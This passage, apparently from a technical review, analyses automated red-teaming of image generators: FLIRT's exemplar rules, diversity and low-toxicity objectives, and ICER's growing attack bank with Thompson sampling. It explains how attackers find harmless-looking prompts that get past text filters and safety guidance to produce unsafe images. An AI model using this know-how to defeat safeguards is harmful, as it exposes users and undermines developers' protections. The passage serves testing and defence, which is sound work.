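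At diversity weights of 0 and 0.25, the new prompt replaces D, the weakest exemplar. At 0.5, the list doesn't change. Replacing D adds 0.35 to effectiveness at every weight, but it also puts two near-copies in the list. That pair contributes only 0.05 to diversity instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.75. The swap raises the combined score only if 0.75 times the weight is less than 0.35, so the weight must be below about 0.47.

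Mehrabi and colleagues describe the diversity objective as an average over all pairs, but their formula is a sum. Using an average would reverse the decision in this example. It would divide the diversity figures by six, so replacing D would lower diversity by 0.125 instead of 0.75. At a weight of 0.5, the new list would score 3.59 and the old one 3.30, so the near-copy would replace D. Only a weight above 2.8 would keep it out.

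With four exemplars, a developer can convert one version into the other by multiplying or dividing the weight by six. Replacing one exemplar changes three pairs in a list of four and nine in a list of ten, so in a longer list diversity counts for more under the sum and for less under the average. A weight that worked well with four exemplars may not suit ten under either version.

### When a simpler calculation is enough

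If the objectives judge each exemplar separately, the algorithm doesn't need to compare whole lists. Effectiveness and low toxicity both work this way, because each exemplar has its own score and the list's score is their sum. Replacing exemplar x changes the total by

score(new prompt) − score(x)

which is largest when x is the exemplar with the lowest score. The greedy version of the algorithm therefore finds the weakest exemplar and replaces it if the new prompt scores higher. It gives the same result as the full version and needs only the stored scores.

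This shortcut fails once diversity counts, because an exemplar's contribution then depends on what else is in the list. The best exemplar to remove may even be the strongest. Suppose the near-copy of A had an effectiveness of 0.95 and diversity had a weight of 1. Leaving the list alone would give a score of 7.70, replacing D would give 7.40, and replacing A, a swap the greedy version would never make, would give 7.75. Replacing A scores highest because the new prompt is a slightly better version of the same attack and the rest of the list stays varied.

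With only four exemplars, the greedy version saves very little time. The full version has to calculate the new prompt's similarity to each of the four, which takes almost no time compared with generating an image.

### Low toxicity

Many image services check the text of a prompt before they generate anything. An attack that describes its subject crudely may fool the generator but never get past such a filter. The low-toxicity objective favours prompts that look harmless, by adding up

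1 − toxicity(x)

over the exemplars in the list. The objective scores the prompt, while the effectiveness objective scores what the target does with it.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested this objective at a weight of 0.5, with effectiveness at 1. If the weakest exemplar in the list has an effectiveness of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.8, its score is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0. A new prompt with an effectiveness of 0.75 and a toxicity of 0.1 scores 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.2 and replaces it. Without the toxicity objective, the new prompt would score 0.15 less than the exemplar and would not replace it. It scores higher than the exemplar at any toxicity weight above about 0.21.

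The scoring rule only considers prompts that have already succeeded, so a prompt still can't enter the list just by looking harmless. A weight of 0.5 also has less influence in the image experiments than this example suggests, because effectiveness can reach 2 per exemplar there, while the toxicity objective can add at most 0.5.

The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Under Jigsaw's definition, toxic comments are those that would probably drive others out of a conversation because they are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This definition doesn't fit image prompts well, because a matter-of-fact description of a violent scene isn't rude and may get a low score even though a filter built for image prompts would block it.

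The scores are also hard to interpret. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, and they point out that a score does not correspond to how severe a text is, how common such texts are or how many people would object to it. Yet FLIRT's scoring rule counts a 0.2 fall in toxicity the same as a 0.1 rise in effectiveness.

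Perspective's errors matter more here than in ordinary use, because the attacker is searching for low scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge. FLIRT will tend to keep prompts that exploit this weakness. Those prompts are useful to a developer whose own filter has the same weakness, but other developers learn little from them. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective also made the opposite error, scoring harmless sentences as toxic merely because they mentioned that someone was gay. An objective built on such scores would push prompts that name certain groups out of the exemplar list, so a developer looking for hateful images of those groups would find fewer.

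The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found that about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The same weight in FLIRT could therefore have different effects in different years. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, it will be impossible to repeat the experiment exactly, and anyone who runs FLIRT with this objective will need another classifier and a new weight to suit it.

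### A list that never grows

FLIRT's exemplar list has a fixed length, so a new prompt can enter only by replacing an old one. The algorithm uses a combined score for effectiveness, diversity and low toxicity to choose between candidate lists, and it leaves the other exemplars where they were. Some later descriptions get this wrong. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, an OpenAI paper by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), describes a set of exemplars that starts small, grows as FLIRT discovers more attacks, and is sorted by the combined score.

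The formula can combine any number of objectives, but Mehrabi and colleagues' main results for the scoring rule use effectiveness alone. In separate experiments, they add either diversity or low toxicity as a second objective.

FLIRT's record of the attacks it has produced keeps growing, but the attacker never receives it as input. FLIRT has no larger bank from which to choose exemplars, so an attack that drops off the exemplar list is lost unless the attacker happens to generate it again. ICER, the system that Chin and colleagues describe, does keep a growing store of past attacks and draws its exemplars from it.

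The fixed list also limits what the diversity objective can do, because the objective compares a new prompt only with the exemplars now in the list. If the attacker has already written 50 versions of an attack but none is in the list, version 51 counts as new. The objective also doesn't affect whether a prompt left out of the list counts as a successful attack. In the worked example, a weight of 0.5 kept the near-copy of A from becoming an exemplar, but the near-copy still counted as one of the run's successes. The attacker could write the same prompt on every later pass, and each copy would count. The more varied exemplars are meant to lead the attacker to write more varied prompts, but the attacker isn't penalised if it doesn't.

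FLIRT's lead author, Mehrabi, has since dropped the fixed list. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Meta that logs every opening prompt it tries and whether it worked, then draws its exemplars from this log. It can show the attacker only successes, or show it both successes and failures and tell it to write something more like the successes. FLIRT normally discards failures, so its attacker can't learn from them what to avoid.

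There is little evidence so far that a longer memory helps. FERRET's main advantage is that it can continue an attack over several turns of conversation. When its developers limited it to a single prompt, as FLIRT is, it succeeded 13.7% of the time against Meta's Llama Maverick, compared with 12.8% for FLIRT. The mean embedding distance between attacks was 0.275 for FERRET and 0.266 for FLIRT. If each success rate comes from 3,900 attacks, as in the main comparison, the difference of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

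## FLIRT: what the experiments found

All four FLIRT update rules beat stochastic few-shot generation on every image generator that Mehrabi and colleagues tested. But the rule with the highest success rate repeated many of its prompts, and on some targets it produced fewer distinct successful attacks than a rule that succeeded less often.

These results are from 2023, and the attacker was the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The four protected versions of Stable Diffusion v1-4 differ in the strength of their safety guidance, which steers images away from unsafe subjects during generation. Each figure is an average over three runs of 1,000 passes, with one run per seed set. The scoring rule used only effectiveness.

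The table gives the success rate for each rule, with the share of unique prompts in brackets. The baseline is stochastic few-shot generation.

| Safety guidance | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | FIFO | LIFO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% (57.1%) | 69.7% (97.3%) | 54.2% (40.3%) | 63.1% (94.2%) | 33.6% (97.8%) |
| Weak | 79.4% (71.6%) | 68.2% (97.1%) | 61.6% (46.9%) | 61.3% (96.6%) | 34.4% (97.3%) |
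| Medium | 90.8% (30.8%) | 56.3% (95.1%) | 54.7% (66.8%) | 49.8% (96.8%) | 23.9% (98.7%) |
| Strong | 84.6% (38.1%) | 41.8% (91.9%) | 67.3% (33.3%) | 38.8% (96.3%) | 18.6% (99.1%) |
| Maximum | 41.0% (88.8%) | 34.6% (96.8%) | 46.7% (47.3%) | 33.3% (97.2%) | 14.1% (98.0%) |

The scoring rule had the highest success rate on four of the five targets. FIFO had the highest on the most protected one, with 46.7% against the scoring rule's 41.0%. That lead means little, because the standard deviation across the three seed sets was 21.4 percentage points for FIFO and 11.9 for the scoring rule. The scoring rule's lead over the baseline is much more reliable. It was 51.6 points on the unprotected model, with a standard deviation of about 14 for each method.

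The scoring rule's success rate was higher with medium-strength guidance than with no protection, so strengthening the guidance did not steadily lower it. The share of unique prompts fell to 30.8% on the same target. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the repetition to the attacker finding one prompt that works very well and then repeatedly writing it or something close to it. A run that settles on such a prompt early will have a high success rate even if the target resists most other attacks.

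### Counting different failures

The two percentages together put limits on how many different successful prompts a run produced. Suppose a run of N prompts has S successes and U different prompts. The remaining N − U prompts are repeats. In the worst case every repeat is a success, which leaves S − (N − U) different successful prompts. There also can't be more of them than there are successes, or than there are different prompts. The number of different successes, D, therefore satisfies

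S + U − N ≤ D ≤ the smaller of S and U

On the unprotected model, scoring-LIFO had 697 successes and 973 different prompts per 1,000, so it found at least 697 + 973 − 1,000 = 670 different successful prompts. The scoring rule had the best success rate, with 852 successes per 1,000, but it produced only 571 different prompts, so it found at most 571 different successful ones. Plain LIFO found at least 573, slightly more than the scoring rule's maximum.

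| Safety guidance | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 423–571 | 670–697 | 314–336 |
| Weak | 510–716 | 653–682 | 317–344 |
| Medium | 216–308 | 514–563 | 226–239 |
| Strong | 227–381 | 337–418 | 177–186 |
| Maximum | 298–410 | 314–346 | 121–141 |

Scoring-LIFO also clearly beats the scoring rule at medium strength. On the other three targets the ranges overlap, so the published figures don't show which rule did better. The two ways of counting differ most on the medium target, where the scoring rule's success rate was nearly four times the baseline's, but it may have produced fewer different successes. FIFO's win on the most protected target is even harder to interpret, since its 467 successes could be 467 different prompts or a few prompts repeated many times.

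This calculation assumes "unique" means that the researchers counted each different prompt once. Mehrabi and colleagues say only that unique prompts are "not repetitive". If they left out every prompt that appeared more than once, the scoring rule could have produced up to 785 different successes on the unprotected model, and it would be unclear whether it ranked above or below scoring-LIFO. Changing one word is also enough to make a prompt unique, so different prompts may expose the same kind of failure.

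### Repetition with other attackers

Mehrabi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other language models as the attacker, BLOOM (3 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 billion), using only the first seed set. The scoring rule again had the highest success rate in nine of the ten combinations of attacker and target. The exception was Falcon against medium guidance, where scoring-LIFO had the highest rate, 74.4%.

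Mehrabi and colleagues see the same pattern of repetition, but the two attackers behaved very differently. With BLOOM and weak guidance, the scoring rule succeeded 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, or at most 39 different prompts in 1,000. The baseline succeeded only 38.0% of the time on the same target but produced at least 338 different successes.

With Falcon, the scoring rule produced few duplicate prompts on most targets. Against the unprotected model, 82.2% of its prompts succeeded and 98.1% were unique, so it produced at least 803 different successful prompts, compared with at most 801 for scoring-LIFO. Its advantage was much clearer with strong guidance, where it produced at least 737 and scoring-LIFO at most 419. The exception was the most protected target, where only 34.0% of its prompts were unique.

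Scoring-LIFO produces more varied failures with GPT-Neo, but not in general. The scoring rule allows an attacker to fill its exemplar list with near-copies, and how often this happens depends on the attacker. Falcon was the largest of the three models, but testing one model of each size with one seed set can't establish that size caused the difference in results.

A developer can also discourage repetition by giving the diversity objective some weight. With the weight on effectiveness fixed at 1, raising the weight on diversity increased the share of unique prompts but lowered the success rate. The diversity objective rewards variety in meaning, which the share of unique prompts doesn't measure.

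### Prompts that look harmless

The low-toxicity objective can help developers test filters that check the text of a prompt, and find innocent-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images. An ordinary user might enter such a prompt with no bad intent.

On the unprotected model, giving this objective a weight of 0.5 cut the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7%. The success rate also fell, from 93.2% to 53.6%, but most of the lost successes were toxic prompts, which are of little use against a text filter. Without the objective, at most 173 prompts in 1,000 were both successful and non-toxic, because only 173 were non-toxic at all. With it, at least 469 were both, because 536 succeeded and only 67 were toxic.

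| Safety guidance | Toxic prompts, weight 0 → 0.5 | Success rate, weight 0 → 0.5 | Non-toxic successes per 1,000, weight 0 → 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% → 6.7% | 93.2% → 53.6% | 105–173 → 469–536 |
| Weak | 43.6% → 0.0% | 84.7% → 98.2% | 411–564 → 982 |
| Medium | 11.5% → 0.4% | 82.0% → 72.7% | 705–820 → 723–727 |
| Strong | 1.2% → 0.5% | 86.8% → 70.0% | 856–868 → 695–700 |
| Maximum | 18.8% → 1.8% | 36.2% → 21.6% | 174–362 → 198–216 |

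With strong guidance, only 1.2% of the prompts were toxic without the toxicity penalty, so the penalty had almost nothing to remove, and it reduced the number of non-toxic successes by more than 150. It makes sense to measure how toxic the attacker's prompts are before adding such a penalty.

The rise in success on the model with weak guidance is hard to explain. It comes from a single seed set, and Mehrabi and colleagues don't report what share of the prompts in this test were unique. The attacker may have found many harmless-looking triggers, or found one and repeated it nearly 1,000 times.

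Perspective API, which supplied the toxicity scores, will shut down within weeks. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for usage requests and is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer could use these to find the threshold at which a replacement classifier flags about as much text as Perspective did, though the two would still classify some individual prompts differently.

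Stable Diffusion has a built-in filter that checks the finished image, so a prompt's low toxicity score doesn't help it get through. The filter compares the image's embedding with those of a fixed list of unsafe subjects and blocks the image if it is too similar to any of them. Mehrabi and colleagues reran the four rules from the first seed set with this filter on. On the otherwise unprotected model, the scoring rule's success rate fell only from 93.2% to 86.3%. FIFO had the highest success rate with weak guidance (80.9%) and with maximum guidance (77.7%), but only 5.8% and 17.5% of its prompts, respectively, were unique.

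### How much comes from the seeds

FLIRT's attacker starts with four human-written prompts, while the baseline's gets none, so some of FLIRT's advantage may come from these seeds rather than from the feedback loop.

The wording of the seeds made a large difference. On the unprotected model, the scoring rule reached 93.2% with seeds that described each scene in detail. The rate fell to 79.3% when the researchers shortened the seeds but kept the original instruction, and to 69.5% when they shortened the instruction as well. The average over all three seed sets was 85.2%, which implies about 93% for the third set, so the brief seeds account for nearly all the variation on this target.

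Success rates under the other rules also varied between runs. LIFO, which keeps three of its four seeds throughout, had a standard deviation of 26.7 percentage points on the unprotected model. FIFO, which discards its seeds, had a standard deviation of only 8.9 points on the same model but 31.5 with weak guidance, perhaps because its list can drift in a different direction on each run.

The researchers also varied how many of the four seeds produced unsafe images. With two unsafe seeds, the scoring rule succeeded more than 90% of the time. With none, it still succeeded a little over 40% of the time, but three of the four harmless seeds hinted at violence or sex, and the instruction above them asked for violent and inappropriate prompts. That rate is also not far above the 33.6% that the baseline averaged without any seeds. Most of FLIRT's lead on this model seems to depend on having a couple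 of seeds that already work.

A run with the four seeds fixed would separate their effect from that of the feedback loop. LIFO is the closest published result, since it replaces only one exemplar. It reached 63.1% on the unprotected model, nearly 30 points above the baseline, and the scoring rule added another 22 points. This suggests that good seeds and feedback both matter, but how much each contributes is uncertain because LIFO still changes one exemplar.

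The attacker did more than reword its seeds, since many of its new prompts had little overlap with any of them. Mehrabi and colleagues compared each new prompt with its closest seed using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also made 1,000 prompts by mechanically swapping words, deleting sentences and adding details, and these stayed much closer to the seeds.

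### A small pool for the baseline

The baseline was also at a disadvantage because its pool held 1,000 prompts, compared with 500,000 in Perez and colleagues' experiment. At the 3.7% failure rate they found, 1,000 prompts would include only about 37 failures, leaving far fewer strong exemplars to choose from.

The smaller pool is fair if the aim is to compare the methods when few images can be generated, and even then the baseline used twice as many images as FLIRT. FLIRT is the better choice for a developer who can generate only a few thousand images. The experiment can't show what would happen with hundreds of thousands, where the baseline would have many more successes to use, while FLIRT's attacker would still use four exemplars at a time.

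### Mistakes by the judge

To test whether FLIRT depends on an accurate judge, the researchers randomly reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of the safe and unsafe labels on images from the unprotected model. The scoring rule's success rate fell from 89.0% to 87.9% to 77.6% as more labels were reversed, but it was still the highest of any method. The baseline's success rate rose slightly, from 36.7% with 5% of the labels reversed to 40.5% with 20%.

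That rise suggests that the success rates themselves include the reversed labels. If a judge reverses a share ε of its labels at random and the true success rate is α, it will on average report

ε + (1 − 2ε) · α

The scoring rule's success rate from the same seeds without added noise was 93.2%. Using that as α, the formula gives 88.9% for ε = 5% and 75.9% for ε = 20%, both close to the published figures. The formula raises a low success rate because the judge mislabels more failed attacks as successes than successes as failures. On this reading, the noise barely affected the scoring rule's attacks, and the apparent decline came almost entirely from measuring them with a less accurate judge.

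The scoring rule may also be robust to this kind of noise. A harmless image that the judge wrongly labels unsafe makes its prompt eligible for the exemplar list, but if the image's scores remain low, the prompt won't replace a strong exemplar. FIFO has no such protection, and its success rate rose from 39.0% to 72.6% and then fell to 39.6% as the noise increased.

Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random, however. If Q16 regularly mistakes a certain kind of harmless picture for an unsafe one, every prompt for such a picture gets a high score and the attacker learns to write more of them. Randomly reversing labels can't reproduce this, because it rewards no particular kind of prompt. Finding such mistakes requires looking at the images, which a later study by another group did.

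### Transfer between targets

Mehrabi and colleagues took the successful prompts from each scoring run and tried them on the other four targets. Prompts that had worked against strong guidance worked at least 97.9% of the time on the three less protected models. Prompts that had worked against the unprotected model worked 72.1% of the time against strong guidance and 54.7% against maximum guidance.

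Attacking the unprotected model first would have worked better against maximum guidance, the most protected target, than attacking that target directly. Of the prompts written for the unprotected model, 93.2% succeeded against it, and 54.7% of those also worked against maximum guidance, or about 51% of all the prompts. A direct attack from the same seeds succeeded only 36.2% of the time, probably because it gave the attacker fewer successes to learn from. Starting with the unprotected model would not have helped against strong guidance, where direct attacks succeeded 86.8% of the time.

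These figures may overstate how broadly the attacks transfer. If the scoring rule led to a few prompts being repeated many times, those few could account for a high transfer rate. The five targets are also settings of one image generator, so they share what it learned from its training data. Transfer rates between generators from different companies might not be the same.

### A language model as the target

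FLIRT's advantage over the baseline was proportionally larger when the target produced text. In this experiment, GPT-Neo was both attacker and target, and ToxiGen was the judge. Scoring-LIFO had the highest attack success rate at 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for the scoring rule and 9.9% for the baseline. It also produced a larger share of unique prompts than the scoring rule, at 95.3% against 84.8%.

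GPT-Neo was an easy target because it has no safety training and tends to continue in the tone of whatever it receives. The attacker's instruction was to write questions likely to draw abusive and hateful replies, and one of the seeds was based on an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Perez and colleagues had already found that offensive questions get more offensive replies, so some of the 52.4% may come from the hostility of the questions. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't try the low-toxicity objective in this experiment, which would have helped to show how much. FLIRT's success rate was far lower in the later test against Meta's Llama Maverick.

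### Newer image generators

Stable Diffusion v1-4 came out in 2022, and image generators have changed a lot since. Amazon has adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models, but *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* gives no success rates for FLIRT. The evidence on newer generators comes from researchers who used FLIRT as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason to make it perform well.

In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring rule on several models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell. They replaced GPT-Neo with LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that can also interpret images, and changed the score to favour harmful images from harmless-looking prompts. An attack counted as successful only if the prompt passed OpenAI's text filter and a judge flagged at least one of three images.

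FLIRT still works on newer image generators, but the choice of judge can change its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by a factor of nearly 40. With Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, FLIRT succeeded 50.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 49.3% on FLUX. With LLaVA Guard, a model built for judging images, the rates were 43.4% and 40.5%. With Google's SafeSearch, they were 1.3% and 0.9%. SafeSearch looks mainly for adult and violent content and flags it cautiously, so it misses many of the harms in this test.

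Ma and colleagues also asked three people to rate 220 of FLIRT's prompts and images for each target. On FLUX, at least one rater counted 30.5% of the attacks as successes, a majority counted 5.0%, and all three agreed on 0.6%. The raters also had to find the prompt harmless-looking, and they may have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's filter, so these figures don't show that Gemma was wrong about nearly all the images. But the raters' disagreement makes any single success rate doubtful. The success rate of Ma and colleagues' own method dropped similarly, from 58.7% with Gemma to 11.0% by majority vote.

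They argue that FLIRT's openly harmful seeds limit its ability to find subtler attacks. The low-toxicity results partly counter this argument, since adding just one objective made the prompts much less toxic on the unprotected model. Still, the attacker began with explicit scenes of violence and sex and had to move away from them. A developer concerned about accidental harm would probably do better to start with seeds that already look harmless.

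### Against attackers with changed weights

Mehrabi and colleagues did not test an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest comparison in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*. Their attacker, Vicuna-7B, rewrites a prompt 30 times, and they sort the versions by how well they worked. They then train Vicuna-7B with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two texts more likely and the worse one less likely. They repeat this process for several rounds.

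This trained attacker beat FLIRT on all nineteen systems in the nudity tests. Against Stable Diffusion 3, it succeeded 97.3% of the time and FLIRT 36.1%. Against OpenAI's DALL-E 3, a commercial service with several unknown safeguards, it succeeded 31.3% of the time and FLIRT never did, though this test used only ten starting prompts. For other kinds of content, the gap was sometimes small. With the GuardT2I filter in place, the trained attacker succeeded 46.6% of the time on violence and FLIRT 35.6%. On discrimination, the trained attacker succeeded 53.3% of the time and FLIRT 50.0%.

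Cao and colleagues' results also show how much FLIRT's success rate depends on the test. They measured a rate of 41.9% against the same strong safety guidance for which Mehrabi and colleagues had reported 84.6% with the scoring rule. Cao and colleagues counted only nudity, while Mehrabi and colleagues counted anything that either classifier flagged. The trained attacker needs more time and more images to train, but it can then rewrite new prompts without further training.

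Their four main measures cover success, similarity to the original image and fluency, but not the variety of the attacks. The trained attacker may be better at getting one requested image past the safeguards without being better at finding many kinds of failure. FLIRT also has weaknesses in finding varied failures. Chin and colleagues later measured a lower success rate and fewer effective strategies for its scoring rule than for their own system, ICER.

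*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train attackers against image generators, rewarding both harmful images and varied prompts. It compared these attackers with two earlier reinforcement-learning methods and three other attacks, but not with FLIRT.

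## ICER: a bank of attacks that grows

Chin and colleagues introduced ICER (In-Context Experience Replay) in November 2024. It keeps attacks that FLIRT would discard. It stores every attack that succeeded or nearly succeeded, and picks three from this bank as exemplars for each new attempt. The name comes from experience replay, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a program stores its past steps and trains on them again. ICER stores past attacks but doesn't change the attacker's weights, and it doesn't need access to the internals of the image generator.

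FLIRT looks for any unsafe picture, while ICER is a jailbreaking system that starts each step with a request for an image the target should not produce. The attacker sees three exemplars from the bank and rewrites the request in a similar way. The target turns the new prompt into an image, and the result gets a score. If the prompt worked or came close, it joins the bank. Some other systems with a growing bank rewrite one stored attack, but ICER rewrites the request and uses the stored attacks only as examples.

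An attack succeeds only if the image is unsafe and the output keeps the meaning of the original request. Without this second requirement, the attacker could turn a request for a violent scene, which the target blocks, into a prompt for a nude, which the target allows. The judge would count the unsafe image as a success, but nobody would have learned whether the target can be made to produce the violent scene. The requirement also keeps the attacker from drifting off its subject, as it can under FLIRT's FIFO rule.

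The drawback is that ICER doesn't count some real failures, such as when a rewritten request produces something unsafe that nobody asked for. A developer would want to know about these.

### Seeds without attacks

The bank starts with three seeds that show how to expand a short image caption into a detailed one. None of them is an attack. FLIRT, by contrast, did much worse when none of its seeds worked as attacks.

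ICER doesn't need human-written attacks because the requests already contain the harmful subject, so the exemplars only have to show the attacker how to rephrase them. FLIRT has no requests, so its seeds have to supply both the subject and the phrasing. A developer using ICER still needs a list of forbidden requests, but writing one is easier than writing working attacks because it requires no knowledge of what gets past the target's safeguards.

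The seeds may help the attacker more than you would expect from their harmless content. Image generators trained on detailed captions tend to follow detailed prompts more closely, and FLIRT did worse with shortened seeds. An attacker that has learned to expand captions will write long prompts from the start, and some of those may work without any deliberate trick.

A bank that starts without attacks needs some early successes to build on, and storing near misses makes these easier to get. ICER can add a prompt that almost worked and try to improve on it. FLIRT's list normally stays the same after a failed attack, so against a well-defended target its attacker could keep imitating the same seeds for a long time. But storing near misses also means that ICER's bank contains prompts that have never worked, which makes it more important to choose well among them.

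### Thompson sampling

FLIRT's scoring rule ranks an exemplar by how well it worked as an attack, while ICER ranks it by how well the attacker does after seeing it. The two rankings can differ because a prompt that beats the target through some peculiarity of its own subject may be a strong attack but a poor example for other requests.

ICER can only find out how useful an exemplar is by using it, and each use takes up a place in the attacker's prompt. If it always chose the exemplars with the best records, it would never learn whether a new one was better, but choosing at random would waste most of its attempts on poor ones. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

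ICER uses a standard solution called Thompson sampling. Each exemplar has a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that represents what its success rate might be. The curve has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is

a / (a + b)

A new exemplar starts at Beta(1,1), where every success rate is equally likely. When the attacker uses the exemplar and the result scores s, the update adds s to a and 1 − s to b. Two full successes turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(3,1), with a mean of 0.75. If the next attempt is a partial failure that scores 0.3, the distribution becomes Beta(3.3,1.7) and the mean falls to 3.3 / 5 = 0.66.

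At each step, ICER draws one random number from every exemplar's distribution and uses the three exemplars with the highest draws. An exemplar with little history has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw even if its mean is ordinary. As its history grows, the distribution narrows and its draws stay close to the mean.

| Record of the exemplar | Distribution | Mean | Chance of a draw above 0.9 |
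|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 10% |
| Two full successes | Beta(3,1) | 0.75 | 27% |
| Two full successes, then a score of 0.3 | Beta(3.3,1.7) | 0.66 | 10% |
| 29 full successes and 9 complete failures | Beta(30,10) | 0.75 | 0.4% |

The second and fourth exemplars have the same mean, but the second is far more likely to get a draw above 0.9. It could turn out to be excellent, whereas there is little left to learn about the fourth.

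When most attacks fail, this scheme strongly favours new exemplars. Suppose the attacker has used an exemplar 20 times, with five full successes and 15 complete failures. Its distribution is Beta(6,16), with a mean of 0.27. An unused exemplar starts at Beta(1,1), which in effect assumes that it works half the time, so it gets a higher draw 73% of the time. On a target that resists most attacks, that assumed success rate is usually too high, so ICER keeps selecting recent additions to the bank. That probably makes the attacks more varied, but ICER also makes less use of its past results for older exemplars.

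The records are also less precise than the mathematics implies. The attacker sees three exemplars at once, and one score can't show which of them helped. A weak exemplar shown beside two strong ones will look better than it is. Requests also differ in difficulty, so an exemplar's record depends partly on which requests it was used for. Both problems shrink as an exemplar appears in more combinations and with more requests, but new exemplars join the bank throughout the run, and the latest ones have short records.

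### Growth and ranking

Chin and colleagues used one image generator with added safety measures to test how much the choice of exemplars matters. They compared a fixed set of hand-made exemplars with three ways of choosing from a growing bank: random choice, Thompson sampling, and epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the exemplars with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random.

All the success rates in this test correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 466, so the test set almost certainly had 466 requests. The rates therefore measure the share of requests the attacker eventually got through, rather than the share of all its prompts that worked.

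| Exemplars | Success rate | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hand-made | 15.24% | 71 |
| Growing bank, random choice | 43.35% | 202 |
| Growing bank, epsilon-greedy | 44.42% | 207 |
| Growing bank, Thompson sampling | 48.71% | 227 |

On these figures, replacing the fixed exemplars with a random choice from a growing bank added 28.1 percentage points, and replacing random choice with Thompson sampling added another 5.4. Growing the bank would then account for more than four fifths of the total improvement.

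But the figure for the fixed exemplars comes from a single pass through the requests, while the runs with a growing bank lasted 2,000 iterations, or about 4.3 per request. In a single pass, the growing bank reached only 24.25%. That is 9.0 points better than the fixed exemplars, or 42 more requests, which is too large a difference to be due to chance but less than a third of the 28.1 points in the table.

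Repeated attempts could explain much of the rest. If every request had the same 15.24% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the fixed exemplars would get through

1 − (1 − 0.1524)^4.3

of them, or about 51%, which is more than ICER managed. That estimate is too high, because some requests are much harder than others and keep failing. The same calculation for the growing bank, starting from 24.25%, predicts about 70%, but the real figure was 48.71%. If the estimate for the fixed exemplars is too high by the same proportion, they would have reached about 36%. Random choice from the growing bank would then be only 7 or 8 points ahead of them, not 28.

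This is a rough guess, since the two shortfalls may not be proportional. It still suggests that growth helped more than ranking, but by a much smaller margin than the table implies.

The benefit of ranking is uncertain too. Thompson sampling succeeded on 25 more of the 466 requests than random choice, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. If the two results came from independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Using the same requests for both methods should reduce that error, but a run's result can also depend on which attacks it happens to find first. Each figure probably comes from one run, because the counts are all whole numbers and averages over several runs rarely would be. Epsilon-greedy beat random choice by only five requests, which is no evidence of a real difference.

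A developer who wants a simple system could therefore keep a growing bank and choose from it at random. But Thompson sampling adds almost no running time, since drawing a few hundred random numbers is much faster than generating an image.

### Against FLIRT

On the same protected generator, ICER succeeded on 48.71% of requests and FLIRT on 34.55%. When Chin and colleagues let both systems run until they stalled, ICER reached 60.94% and FLIRT 47.85%, which narrowed the gap only from about 14 points to 13. Even with the extra time, FLIRT succeeded on 223 requests, slightly fewer than ICER had in 2,000 iterations, so a difference in speed doesn't fully explain the gap.

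ICER's lead doesn't seem to depend on Thompson sampling. Choosing at random from the growing bank gave 43.35%, which is 8.8 points above FLIRT, even though FLIRT ranks its exemplars. This is better evidence that a long memory helps than FERRET's very narrow lead over FLIRT on single prompts.

Besides memory, the two systems differ in their seeds, their standards for judging exemplars and the number of exemplars they give the attacker. Limiting ICER's bank to four exemplars and changing nothing else would test more directly whether the extra memory matters.

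Chin and colleagues also ran FLIRT themselves, replacing its attacker, GPT-Neo, with a newer model. GPT-Neo was small even for 2023, so the change may well have helped FLIRT. But FLIRT's results were very different with BLOOM and Falcon as attackers, so a result with one new attacker might not hold with another.

The researchers also tested FLIRT on a task it wasn't designed for. Its success rates in this comparison correspond to whole numbers of the same 466 requests, so they apparently scored it request by request. FLIRT's original scoring doesn't reward staying close to a particular request, so it will do worse on a test that requires this. ICER is probably the better choice for a developer with a list of requests to check, but this comparison can't show which system finds more failures when the attacker can choose the subject.

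Chin and colleagues state that ICER leads by at least 10%, but two of the leads in their results are 5.6 and 8.95 percentage points. The statement could still hold if they mean a relative increase, because 5.6 points is an increase of at least 10% over any rate up to 56%. A reader who takes the 10% to mean percentage points will think the smallest lead is almost twice as large as it is.

### The effective number of strategies

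To compare variety, the researchers had a language model label each attack with the strategy it used, such as presenting the request as a work of art. They then calculated the effective number of strategies. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i, this number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

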